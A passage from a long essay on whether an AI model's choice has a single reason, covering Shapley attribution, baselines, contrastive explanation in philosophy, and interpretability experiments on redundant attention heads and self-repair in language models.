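If the baseline is (1, 1), the output starts at 1. Putting in the 3 first raises it from 1 to 3, and the 4 then raises it from 3 to 12. In the other order, the 4 raises it from 1 to 4, and the 3 raises it from 4 to 12. The 3 adds 2 or 8, an average of 5, and the 4 adds 9 or 3, an average of 6. These shares add up to 11, the total increase from 1 to 12.

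| Baseline | Effect of the 3 alone | Effect of the 4 alone | Extra effect of both together | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 and 6 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 and 6 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 0 | 9 | 7.5 and 4.5 |

In every row, each input's share is its effect alone plus half of the extra effect. The extra effect is split equally because the rule gives factors with the same role the same share. This is sensible for two people splitting a bill, who need a split they both accept as fair. But an explanation is supposed to report what the inputs did, and nothing in the multiplication assigns half of the extra effect to each input.

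Dividing the extra effect can also hide important differences. In the example of two rocks thrown at a window, each rock has a Shapley value of 1/2 whether each was enough to break the window or both were needed. The degree of responsibility does separate these cases, since it is 1/2 for each rock in the first and 1 in the second.

Another solution is to leave the extra effect undivided and list it separately. It is +1 when both rocks were needed, because neither does anything alone, and −1 when each was enough, because the second adds nothing. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) recommends measures of this kind because ordinary Shapley values do not show whether features reinforce or duplicate each other. *SPEX* (2025) gives the example of a favourable review containing "never" and "fails". The positive meaning comes from the combination, but methods that score single words credit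 it to each word. Butler (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found that including such combinations reproduced language models' outputs about 20 per cent more faithfully than scoring features one by one. These results favour Lewontin's side, since the more accurate description assigns some of the effect to combinations rather than to any single feature.

Lewontin also criticised the usual response to his objection, which is to explain differences across a population instead of a single result. If the first input stays close to 3 while the second ranges from 1 to 10, nearly all the variation in the product comes from the second. Nearly all of it comes from the first if the ranges are exchanged, even though 3 × 4 is the same calculation in both populations. The same caution applies to the hotel experiment by Baig, Gillani and Ali, which varied prices over a chosen range. If the invented hotels had all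 cost about the same, price would have accounted for less of the measured influence, even with the same language models.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

The hotel's Shapley values also depend on the baseline. The values of 0.45, 0.20 and 0.117 come from comparing it with a hotel that has none of the five features. If we compare it instead with a typical hotel that already has breakfast and a pool, price gets 2/3, distance and reviews get 1/6 each, and breakfast and the pool get nothing. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) warns that a feature can be relevant from one baseline and irrelevant from another.

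Both sets of numbers are right. They differ in whether the pool is something to be explained or is taken as given. For data in tables, however, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that there is rarely a neutral baseline, and that choosing between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the result.

We could try to avoid the choice by averaging over real data, taking the output "without" the pool to be the average output for all hotels that share this hotel's other features. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this method can give credit to features the model ignores, because those features carry information about others that it uses. They trained a simple model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten variables. The model ignored seven of them, but the method still gave all seven some credit. In the same way, if hotels with a gym usually have a good price, a gym could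 get some credit for our network's recommendation, although the network has no input for gyms.

The route from the baseline to the actual input is also a choice. *Integrated Gradients*, a popular method for neural networks, moves all the inputs together in a straight line and adds up each input's small effects along the way. For 3 × 4, it gives the same shares as the Shapley value, whatever the baseline. But suppose the output is the first input times the square of the second, both inputs are 1, and the baseline is (0, 0). The Shapley value gives each input 1/2, while Integrated Gradients gives the first 1/3 and the second 2/3.

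### Disagreement and the impossibility theorems

*Feature attribution* methods assign credit to a model's inputs, and people who use them often get conflicting answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers also compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement. They then showed data scientists conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

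More recent work suggests that much of this disagreement is systematic. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace it to five design choices, including the baseline, the route and the meaning of a feature's absence. They argue that it is "usually ill-posed" to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because each follows from different assumptions. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) found a similar pattern among 12 methods that credit a language model's training examples instead of its inputs. Methods based on the same idea agreed closely, but methods from different families consistently agreed less.

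Disagreement alone doesn't show that the question has no answer, since all but one of the methods might be mistaken. But in the examples above, the methods disagree even though each correctly calculates what its definition specifies, which is what we should expect if "how much did the price matter?" is ambiguous. To show that one set of shares is the true one, someone would have to show that its definition captures what the traveller meant.

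*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a different kind of limit. Its main theorem covers methods that are *complete*, meaning that the shares add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output, and *linear*, meaning that when features don't interact, each gets the share it would get by itself. These methods include Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used set of tools based on Shapley values.

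Even when a network uses only one feature, the credit that feature gets may not match the effect of changing it slightly. Suppose a network scores hotels only by their nightly price, and the baseline is €200. For a hotel at €100, completeness requires price to get credit for the whole difference between the scores at €100 and €200. If those scores happen to be equal, price gets 0, even if a €5 increase would change the score sharply. If they are far apart but the score is flat around €100, price gets large credit even though a €5 increase would not change the score.

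Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any share of the credit a feature might receive and any behaviour near the actual input, a moderately flexible class of networks contains a network with both. Knowing only the share therefore doesn't guarantee a better-than-chance prediction of what changing the feature would do. They also used trained networks on eight datasets to test how well attribution methods predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output is sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance. Simpler methods that use only the network's behaviour near the input sometimes did better on tabular data, but not on images.

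Two methods could agree perfectly and both leave the user guessing, so the theorem does not show that methods must disagree, although Sarpong and Commey read it that way. Each precise question a user asks about what the network would do still has an answer, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend finding it directly, by changing the feature and running the network again. The theorem counts against using one number to answer several questions.

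*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) considers features that carry nearly the same information, such as a loan applicant's income and ratio of debt to income. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points may differ in which one they rely on more. The paper proves that no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining, and always put one such feature ahead of the other. In 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets it examined, rankings changed after retraining. This is a serious problem for a bank that retrains its model and has to tell applicants why it rejected them. But the assistant that answered our traveller was one network with fixed weights, and the theorem does not rule out that it had a definite ranking.

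### When one factor leads

Lewontin's objection does not apply to his two bricklayers or to a purely additive network, in which each feature contributes the same amount whatever the others are. In the hotel's total, for example, a good price adds 3 in all 120 orders, so there is no extra effect to divide. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that for an additive model, once the baseline is fixed, every method that meets three common requirements must give the same shares. It also proves that for approximately linear models, such methods give similar results, provided that small changes to the model do not change the shares abruptly.

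The decision is not additive, because of the threshold, but there is still a good argument that price matters most. If the network recommends a hotel with a pool but a poor price, it will still recommend the hotel when we exchange the pool for a good price. The reverse exchange can fail, since price and distance together are enough for a recommendation but pool and distance are not. The same is true of price compared with each of the other features.

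A critic of exact shares can accept this, since one can consistently deny that price contributed precisely 45 per cent and still hold that it counted for more than the pool. Price comes first by both Shapley calculations and both counts of sufficient reasons, and it ties for first by degree of responsibility. The exchange argument also places distance ahead of the pool, so anyone who finds the argument convincing has grounds for rejecting the two indices that put the pool ahead of distance. The ranking of factors in a network like this one can therefore be determinate even if their percentage shares are not.

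However, the ranking describes what the features can do under the network's rule, and the network may not have used them all in this case. The price-first and price-last networks from the previous section recommend the same hotels as the original, so price has a Shapley value of 0.45 in all three. Yet the price-last network didn't use price to produce this recommendation. The degree of responsibility reflects this if we include the hidden units among the variables, because price then has some responsibility for the recommendation in the price-first network but none in the price-last network. An assistant built on the price-last network could be right to say that price generally counts most in its recommendations, but wrong to say that it recommended this hotel mainly for its price.

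Price's lead also depends on comparing the hotel with one that lacks all five features. A traveller who had already limited the search to cheap hotels would want to know what made this one stand out among them. If the baseline has a good price but none of the other features, price gets a share of 0, distance leads with 1/2, and reviews, breakfast and the pool get 1/6 each.

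## Asking why this rather than that

In the last calculation, the amount of credit that price received depended on which other hotel we compared this one with. People make such comparisons in conversation when they ask why you recommended this hotel rather than that one. The alternative in such a question is called the *foil*. Some philosophers think that most requests for an explanation have a foil, even when nobody mentions it. If so, "why did you recommend this hotel?" may seem to have no single answer only because it leaves out the foil.

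### Questions with a missing half

Fred Dretske's "Contrastive Statements" (1972) shows that emphasis alone can decide whether a statement about someone's reason is true. Clyde, a contented bachelor, will inherit a fortune only if he marries by a certain age. He has an easy-going relationship with Bertha, whose work keeps her abroad for most of the year, so he marries her and goes on living as before. The reason Clyde *married* Bertha was to get the inheritance. But it is false that the reason he married *Bertha* was to get the inheritance, since he could have got it by marrying someone else. The first statement contrasts the marriage with staying single, and the second contrasts it with marrying another woman.

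Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981) uses a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest asked him why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

Van Fraassen (1980) built a general theory on such cases in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean "why did he eat it rather than give it back to Eve?" or "why did he eat the apple rather than some other fruit?" "Because he was hungry" answers only the first. On this theory, a why-question has the form "why P, in contrast to the other members of X?", where X is a set of alternatives called the *contrast class*. Speakers seldom state the contrast class because context usually makes it obvious.

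Changing the contrast class can leave a question with no answer. Paresis is a brain disease that syphilis causes in some people who don't get treatment. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis and his brothers don't, we can answer that he had untreated syphilis. But if everyone at his country club had untreated syphilis too, that doesn't explain why he has paresis and the other members don't. Similarly, if two hotels had the same features, no feature could explain why an assistant chose one rather than the other. Baig, Gillani and Ali found that the order of a list affects language models' choices, so the explanation might be the order in which the hotels were listed.

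### A cause that makes the difference

A good answer has to favour the fact over its foil, but "favour" is hard to define. Van Fraassen considers Bengt Hansson's proposal that a good answer makes the fact more probable than the average member of the contrast class. By that standard, "she took vitamin C" explains why a woman recovered from a cold rather than staying ill, even if vitamin C does nothing, because nearly everyone who takes it recovers.

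Lipton's *Making a Difference* starts from a proposal by the philosopher David Lewis that uses causes instead of probabilities. For Lewis, we explain why one thing happened rather than another by citing a cause of the first that would not have been a cause of the second. For example, Monash University's invitation explains why Lewis went there in 1979 rather than to Oxford. His wish to be among friends doesn't, because he had good friends in both places. Lipton objects that if Oxford had also invited Lewis, Monash's invitation would still pass Lewis's test but wouldn't explain why he chose Monash.

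Lipton therefore requires the explanation to cite something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the case of the foil. The invitation from Monash explains the choice only if Oxford didn't send one.

Lipton also explains why foils are useful. Someone who asks why a thing happened often wants to know what would have been different beforehand if it hadn't, but there may be too many possibilities. The original hotel network would have rejected its hotel if the hotel had lacked price and distance, or price and the pool, or any of the other five joint causes. The plain question leaves open which of these to imagine. A foil replaces "not this" with a particular alternative and holds fixed everything the two cases have in common, including similarities the questioner doesn't know about.

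### Three hotels

Suppose an assistant compares two hotels at a time. It adds up each hotel's features with the same weights as before (3 for price, 2 for distance and 1 each for reviews, breakfast and a pool) and recommends the hotel with the strictly higher total. Hotel A is the one we have been discussing.

| Hotel | Features | Total | What A has that this hotel lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all five | 8 | – |
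| B | price, distance | 5 | reviews, breakfast, pool |
| C | distance, reviews, breakfast, pool | 5 | price |

"Why A rather than C?" has one answer, price, because the hotels differ only in price and would otherwise have tied. Unlike the answers in the earlier cases of preemption, this one doesn't depend on how the network works inside. Any network that follows this rule must have used A's price, because it would have made a different recommendation if that price had been poor.

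"Why A rather than B?" is harder to answer. A has good reviews, breakfast and a pool, and B has none of them. Any one of the three would have been enough, since it would have given A a total of 6 against 5. The choice is overdetermined again, and nothing in the addition singles out one of the three. Lipton leaves this problem open, saying that a fuller account would have to cover cases with several differences, whether they work in the same direction or against each other.

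The question of why one option was chosen rather than another can have a single answer even when some differences favor each option. Suppose hotel D scores 3, all of it from its central location and good reviews. B beats D by 5 to 3 because of B's price, despite D's reviews. The choice of A over B has no single answer because A has three advantages over B and each was enough on its own.

A rival answer is A's good price. With a poor price, A would have scored 5 and would not have beaten B. Price is the only feature of A whose loss alone would have prevented its win, so it is a but-for cause of that win. But B has a good price too, so by Lipton's standard price cannot explain the choice of A over B, just as Monash's invitation could not explain a choice of Monash over Oxford if Oxford had also sent one. If both hotels had had a poor price, A would still have won, by 5 to 2.

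The answers differ because Lipton holds fixed what the hotels have in common, while the but-for test changes A and leaves B alone. *Why this and not that?* (2025), which expresses contrastive explanation in formal logic, distinguishes explaining why two similar things have different properties from comparing a thing with a hypothetical version of itself. So "why A rather than B?" is ambiguous even though it names a foil.

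If the traveller asks what A has that B lacks, the complete answer is that A has at least one of good reviews, breakfast and a pool. This is more informative than the complete reason for the original recommendation, which amounted to the network's whole rule, because the traveller learns that price and distance did not separate these two hotels. But the answer is still a disjunction, so it does not give the traveller a single consideration.

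### Contrasts on both sides

Schaffer goes further than Lipton and argues that causation itself is contrastive. Weber and De Bal (2015), in *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics*, report that he defines a causal relation as having the form "c rather than c\* causes e rather than e\*", where c is the cause, e is the effect, and c\* and e\* are their alternatives. They also report that such a claim is typically true if e\* would have happened had c\* happened.

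In an example from Schaffer's *Causal Contextualism*, a train switch has three settings. "Local" takes the train slowly to the station, "express" takes it there quickly, and "broken" sends it to disaster. Someone sets the switch to "local". Setting it to "local" rather than "broken" caused the passengers to arrive. Setting it to "local" rather than "express" did not, since they would have arrived either way, but it did cause them to arrive slowly rather than quickly.

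We can restate the dispute about hotels A and B in this form.

- A's good price rather than a poor one caused A to beat B rather than tie. This is true.
- A's good reviews rather than poor ones caused A to beat B rather than tie. This is false, because breakfast and the pool would have been enough.
- A's having all three extras rather than none caused A to beat B rather than tie. This is true.

These statements don't conflict, because each contrasts its cause with a different alternative. But in none of the true ones is the cause a single extra. A defender of Schaffer's earlier view, that each overdetermining factor is a cause, could point out that the test holds only "typically".

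Weber and De Bal give a genetic example with the same structure. A guinea pig has two copies of a gene for coat colour, and one copy of the B version is enough to make it black. If an animal has two B copies, having BB rather than bb caused its black coat, but having BB rather than Bb did not. Neither copy made the difference by itself. A geneticist who knows this has answered both questions and wouldn't look for a further fact about which copy was *the* cause.

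### What fixes the foil

A critic can object that the traveller only asked "why this hotel?" and did not mention B or C. Price explains the choice of A over C, but A and B don't differ in price. If nothing determines which comparison the traveller meant, the original question is still indeterminate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism* lists setting the contrast class among the general challenges for contrastive theories, and Schaffer admits that there is no obvious general way to recover the contrasts behind a causal claim.

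The questioner's interest may determine which cause counts as the reason. Van Fraassen borrows an example from N. R. Hanson in which several people explain the same road death. A doctor cites bleeding, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a faulty brake, and a town planner the tall shrubs at the bend. Van Fraassen points out that we can't just combine these answers, because the planner holds the faulty brake fixed and imagines the road without the shrubs, while the carriage-builder holds the shrubs fixed and imagines a working brake.

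What the questioner takes for granted can have a similar effect. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) use a definition of explanation that is relative to a set of situations under consideration. If a traveller considers only central hotels, a good price alone explains the original network's recommendation, because price and distance together are enough. But good reviews, breakfast and a pool together also explain it, so taking the location for granted doesn't guarantee a single explanation. Some travellers also ask why without having a particular alternative in mind.

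Another candidate is the runner-up, the option that would have won if A had not been available. Its advantage is that it depends on the network and not on the listener. But B and C both have a total of 5, so there is no unique runner-up here. Even where there is one, a tiny change in the weights could put another hotel in second place and completely change the explanation, although A would still win by about the same margin.

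We could instead include every option the system represented, and ask why it chose A rather than B or C. But Northcott (2008) argues that contrastive causation is well defined only if all the alternatives to the cause are related to the alternative effects in the right way, or none of them are. The train switch fails this condition if the alternatives are "broken" and "express", since only one of them would have stopped the passengers from arriving. The hotels raise a similar problem, because A's advantage over C has nothing in common with its advantages over B. The assistant could say that A had the highest total, or explain each comparison separately, but no single feature explains both.

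Montminy and Russo (2015), in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, deny that the conversation has to supply a contrast. In their view, one event causes another if some relevant change to the first would have made a significant difference to the second. Which changes are relevant depends on the circumstances and on general human interests and norms, not on what particular speakers have in mind. So, except in borderline cases, there is a fact about whether one event caused another.

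Montminy and Russo argue that some examples in which causal claims seem to depend on the conversation really describe different situations. In one, an assassin shouts "Fire!" to his partner, and the victim hears it, ducks and survives. The shout saved the victim if a silent signal would otherwise have led to a fatal shot, but not if a crowd was already carrying the victim out of range. Similarly, if an assistant had only A and C to choose from, C would be the natural foil no matter who asked. However, Montminy and Russo say their definition would need revising for overdetermination, so we can't use it to determine which of A's extra features explains why the assistant chose A over B. It also defines what it is to be *a* cause, and a choice can have several.

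The best reply to the critic is that an answer can depend on the question and still report a fact. Van Fraassen compares explanations to neighbours. A person is a neighbour only in relation to someone else, but there is a fact about who lives next door to whom. In the same way, price made the difference between A and C even if nobody ever asks about C. Van Fraassen also holds that context selects only from objectively relevant factors, so a questioner's interest in curtains could not make their colour a reason for a network that has no information about them.

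Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, reaches a related conclusion about causation. He criticises the idea that there is an objective fact about whether two events stand in "the causal relation", but he objects to the assumption that there is only one such relation, not to the claim that causal facts are objective. We can likewise reject the assumption that a choice has a single reason and still hold that there are objective facts about reasons, even if those facts are relative to a foil. But this doesn't supply a foil for a traveller who hasn't chosen one, and it doesn't make one of A's three extras the reason A won over B.

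### One word out of a whole vocabulary

Researchers have applied contrastive questions to trained networks too. *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2022) illustrates this with a picture of a spoonbill, a pink wading bird. The answer to "why spoonbill?" highlights its body and head. The answer to "why spoonbill rather than flamingo?" highlights the neck, which lacks a flamingo's S-shape, and the answer to "why spoonbill rather than fox?" highlights the whole bird.

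Those examples are invented, but the paper also shows the output of a contrastive method on a picture of a bullmastiff with a cat. When used to explain why the network chose "bullmastiff" rather than "boxer", the method highlighted both the dog's heavy jowls and the cat. A foil therefore doesn't guarantee a single factor in a trained network either. The method uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the network is to small changes, so it doesn't show whether either feature alone would have been enough.

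Language models present a further difficulty because they don't choose from just a few options. They produce text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If it has written "I recommend Hotel" and the next token is "A", the alternatives include "B" and "C", but also "Z", "because" and tens of thousands of others. The list had no Hotel Z, which explains why the model didn't write "Z", while grammar explains why it didn't write "because". If the foil is everything the model could have written, the explanation has to cover all these alternatives at once.

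Once we choose a foil, we can ignore the rest of the vocabulary. With the usual conversion, the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is

probability of A ÷ probability of B = e^(score of A − score of B),

where e is about 2.718. Suppose the hotels' totals serve as the scores, so that "A" has 8 and "B" and "C" have 5 each. "A" is then e³, or about 20, times as probable as "B". If these were the only three tokens, their probabilities would be 91, 4.5 and 4.5 per cent. Adding a thousand other tokens with a score of 0 lowers them to 70, 3.5 and 3.5 per cent, but "A" is still about 20 times as probable as "B".

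This also gives the comparison with B a more definite answer. Reviews, breakfast and the pool each add 1 to the score of "A", so each multiplies the odds of "A" over "B" by about 2.7. We can therefore say exactly how much each extra contributed to the model's preference, at least when the features add up. But if the model always writes the most probable token, any one extra would have been enough for "A" to beat "B", and the choice is overdetermined as before. If it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, as many assistants do, the features explain why "A" was 20 times as likely as "B", but not why "A" came up on this occasion.

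Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig introduced contrastive explanations for language models in a 2022 paper. They pointed out that a model has to get many things right about the next word, such as its part of speech, tense and meaning, and that ordinary attribution methods mix the evidence for all of these. In one example, a model continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". They asked which input words made it choose "barking" over "crying", rather than only why it wrote "barking". Their contrastive explanations agreed better with known rules of grammar than ordinary ones did, and they helped people predict which of two words a model would choose.

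*The Unheard Alternative* (2025) extends the approach to models that turn speech into text. In its example, a model translates a spoken sentence containing "curious" and has to choose between the feminine "curiosa" and the masculine "curioso". An explanation of why it wrote "curiosa" includes everything in the recording that conveys curiosity, while an explanation of why it wrote "curiosa" rather than "curioso" covers only the choice of gender. The paper gives two contrastive explanations of this choice, one scoring the preference as a difference and the other in relative terms.

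Whether a feature counts for or against an output can depend on how we measure the preference. Suppose the model gives "curiosa" a probability of 0.6 and "curioso" 0.3, and that removing one sound from the recording changes these to 0.3 and 0.1. The difference between them falls from 0.3 to 0.2, so by this measure the sound favoured "curiosa". But the ratio of "curiosa" to "curioso" rises from 2 to 3, so by that measure the sound favoured "curioso". The two measures disagree because removing the sound also moved probability to other words.

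Contrastive methods also need a procedure for choosing the foil, and *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) gives one for studying language models' mistakes. The researchers start at the token where the model went wrong and, from the model's ten most probable tokens at that point, take the highest-ranked one that would plausibly have led to a more correct answer. If there isn't one, they look at the top ten tokens of a stronger model from the same family, and if that fails too, they choose a suitable token themselves.

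The foil therefore depends partly on the model's own ranking and partly on what the researchers consider a better answer. Sometimes it comes from another model, so the model under study may never have come close to choosing it. This is reasonable when the aim is to find a fault. Lipton makes a similar point about a car that belches black smoke. A mechanic needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally, and a full list of the causes of the smoke would include many things the engine needs to run. But a mistake may have several possible corrections, and comparing the wrong token with one of them may highlight different words than comparing it with another.

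## What experiments find inside language models

We designed the hotel network to be overdetermined, so we can't use it to learn whether trained language models are overdetermined too. To find out, researchers change parts of a model while it runs and see what happens to the output.

Most modern language models are stacks of layers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and a block of neurons that processes the result. Every head and block adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the score of each possible next token. This resembles the hotel's sum, except that what later parts of the model add can depend on what earlier parts have added.

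### What removing one part can miss

Most of these experiments are but-for tests. A researcher ablates one part and, if the output hardly changes, concludes that the part did little. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that this method systematically misses redundant causes. Suppose either of two neurons alone would raise a third neuron's activation from 0 to 0.9, and both together raise it to 0.95, because it is near its maximum. Removing one lowers the activation by only 0.05. Researchers usually keep only parts whose effect exceeds some cutoff, so with a cutoff of 0.1 they would discard both neurons, even though removing both together would lower the activation to 0.

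The problem in this example is the test, and a better one that removes both neurons finds the missing causes. Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet shown two parts of a large language model overdetermining an output at the same time. When several parts promote the same output, their effects usually add up, and each makes a measurable difference.

Whether a cause looks redundant also depends on how large a part we remove. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model with a unit that distinguishes function words, such as "of", from content words. Ablating that unit had almost no effect on the model's predictions, because training had spread the same distinction over many units. The paper recommends ablating the direction in activation space that represents the distinction, which removes it from all the units at once. So the redundant units may all carry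 a single feature.

Mueller's other criticism is that dependence is not always transitive. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker survived because he ducked, and he ducked because of the boulder, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, one part of a network can affect a second part, which in turn affects the output, even though removing the first part leaves the output unchanged.

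Mueller found a practical consequence of this in Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list with "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. Samuel Marks and colleagues had shown that the model does this with two mechanisms. One counts, by favouring the next item in any sequence, and the other copies patterns from earlier in the text. But the search had kept only features that affected the final answer, so the counting feature, in layer 3, seemed to have no cause. Mueller repeated the search, looking for whatever affected the counting feature itself. He found features that respond to particular numbers (layer 0), sequences of numbers (layer 1) and increasing sequences (layer 2).

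These intermediate steps were an ordinary causal chain that the first search had missed. If counting and copying both contributed to the model's writing "4", then it wrote "4" because of both, as with Maria's price and commission.

Undamaged models may contain many cases like the hiker's boulder. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, ran about 100,000 tokens of text through models from seven families and compared what neighbouring layers added to the running total. Their measure is 1 for contributions in the same direction, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for those in opposite directions. In five of the families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the measure was typically between −0.15 and −0.3 for neighbouring layers, so each layer partly reversed the one before. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern.

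When researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. They suggest that a layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. If so, finding that a consideration was active inside a model doesn't show that it influenced the output, because the next layer may have cancelled it.

### Heads that take over

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case of redundancy in a language model. The researchers studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, by an average margin of 3.56 points. The researchers traced most of this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Three of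 these, the "name movers", copy the right name to the output.

The researchers ablated heads by replacing their activity with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. When they ablated all three name movers, the margin fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over. The researchers called the eight most influential of these other heads "backup name movers".

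The size of the margin also limits what Mueller's concession can show. Removing a head that contributes 0.3 points would measurably reduce a margin of 3.56, but the model would still prefer the same name. The choice can therefore be overdetermined even when the contributions to the score add up neatly, as with the hotel's total of 8.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In one example, when they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, those in layer 20 contributed more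 to the leading answer's score. Some later blocks of neurons, which normally lower that score, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component that acts in the intact model is then responsible for the output, or the ones that compensate for its loss. They suggest that Halpern's work on actual causation may help. His modified definition gave a clear answer for the price-first hotel network, whose backup unit was off. A backup that acts only after damage played no part in the intact model's output, just as Alice's desire to send e-mail may have played no part on the day she went to see her assistant. In such a case there is a fact about which component produced the output, but a simple ablation does not reveal it.

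### Were the backups idle?

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find backups by removing parts jointly. They ablated each of GPT-2 small's other 141 heads with the three name movers in place and again without them, then ranked the heads by how much the effect of ablation grew. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. Their method's figure fell to 40 per cent when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

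Ablating the name movers lowered the average margin on the tested prompts from 2.57 to 2.29 points, while the eight backups' direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Before the ablation, the backups as a group already contributed about a third as much as they did afterwards.

Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs, which is the kind of test that Halpern's modified definition requires. Removing the name movers lowered the margin by 0.28 points when the backups could react and by 0.85 points when they couldn't, so simple ablation understated the effect by about two thirds. But with the backups held fixed, the right name still led by 1.72 points on average, so the three name movers together were not a but-for cause of a typical choice.

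The method worked less well elsewhere. In 11 of 12 tests on four kinds of mechanism, the ranking agreed with a separate measure of how much repair each head did, but the average correlation across all 12 was only 0.12. In eight other models, however, adding the heads the method selected to an incomplete circuit always helped more than adding random heads.

Gong and colleagues prove that testing single parts of an intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant part. They conclude that a causal explanation of a self-repairing model must include its backups. That is right if the explanation should cover how the model would behave after damage. But an explanation of a particular output can leave out a completely dormant backup, because the backup did nothing to produce that output.

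*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) examined the same backups one head at a time. It used an *interchange intervention*, which replaces an internal state with the state the network would have had on another input, in this case a sentence with three unrelated names. The table shows how much some of the backup heads contribute to the margin, measured by how much the margin falls when each head is ablated. A negative number means the head favours the wrong name.

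| Backup head | Contribution with the name movers in place | Contribution without them |
|---|---|---|
| L10H2 | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| L11H2 | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| L10H10, L10H1, L9H0 | – | changes by at most 0.02 |

L10H2 comes close to being an idle backup. L11H2 was far from idle, but it reduced the model's preference for the right answer until the name movers were removed. The other three heads contribute about the same amount with or without the name movers, so they were not idle backups. Although all five heads are called backups, there is a fact about what each was doing before the name movers were removed.

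Mueller recommends activating parts as well as removing them, and results for a name mover head called L9H9 show why. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated it in a normal run, the margin fell by only 0.29 points. When they gave the head its normal activity during a run on the sentence with unrelated names, the margin rose by 2.58 points. So the head can raise the margin substantially by itself but is hardly needed when the rest of the network is working normally. Someone who asks how much L9H9 mattered could mean either effect, and each has a definite size.

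The same is true of larger groups. Ablating all 144 heads reduced the margin by 3.68 points, while ablating only the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified reduced it by about 4.8. The other 118 heads add 1.44 points to the margin when the 26 are working, but shift it 1.08 points toward the wrong name when the 26 are ablated. The 1.44-point figure is the relevant one for explaining an output of the intact model.

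None of this yet shows two components doing the same job at the same moment, but *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes connections where this might happen. It sorts the connections in the same circuit into AND gates, where several inputs are needed together, OR gates, where any one input is enough, and ADDER gates, where each input adds something. The OR gates usually join parts in nearby layers. If both inputs to an OR gate were active when the model produced its answer, they would be like the two vandals' rocks hitting the window together. But one input may have kept the other inactive, which would make the case more like Suzy and Billy.

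### A task with no strong backup

Some abilities lack a backup as effective as the one for names. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how four models distinguish people from inanimate things. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" for one like "storm". For each sentence, the researchers compared a model's average score across more than 400 nouns for people with its average across a similar number of inanimate nouns.

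They ranked the connections between the model's parts by their estimated effect on this difference, and kept just enough to reproduce at least 85 per cent of the effect of changing the verb. They then ablated the 20 highest-ranked connections by replacing each one's activity with its activity on the paired sentence. For comparison, they also ablated other sets of 20 from the top 200.

| Model | Connections in the main circuit | Effect left after ablating the top 20 | Effect left after ablating the most damaging other 20 |
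|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 1.4% | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 3.1% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 5.6% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 1.5% | 58% |

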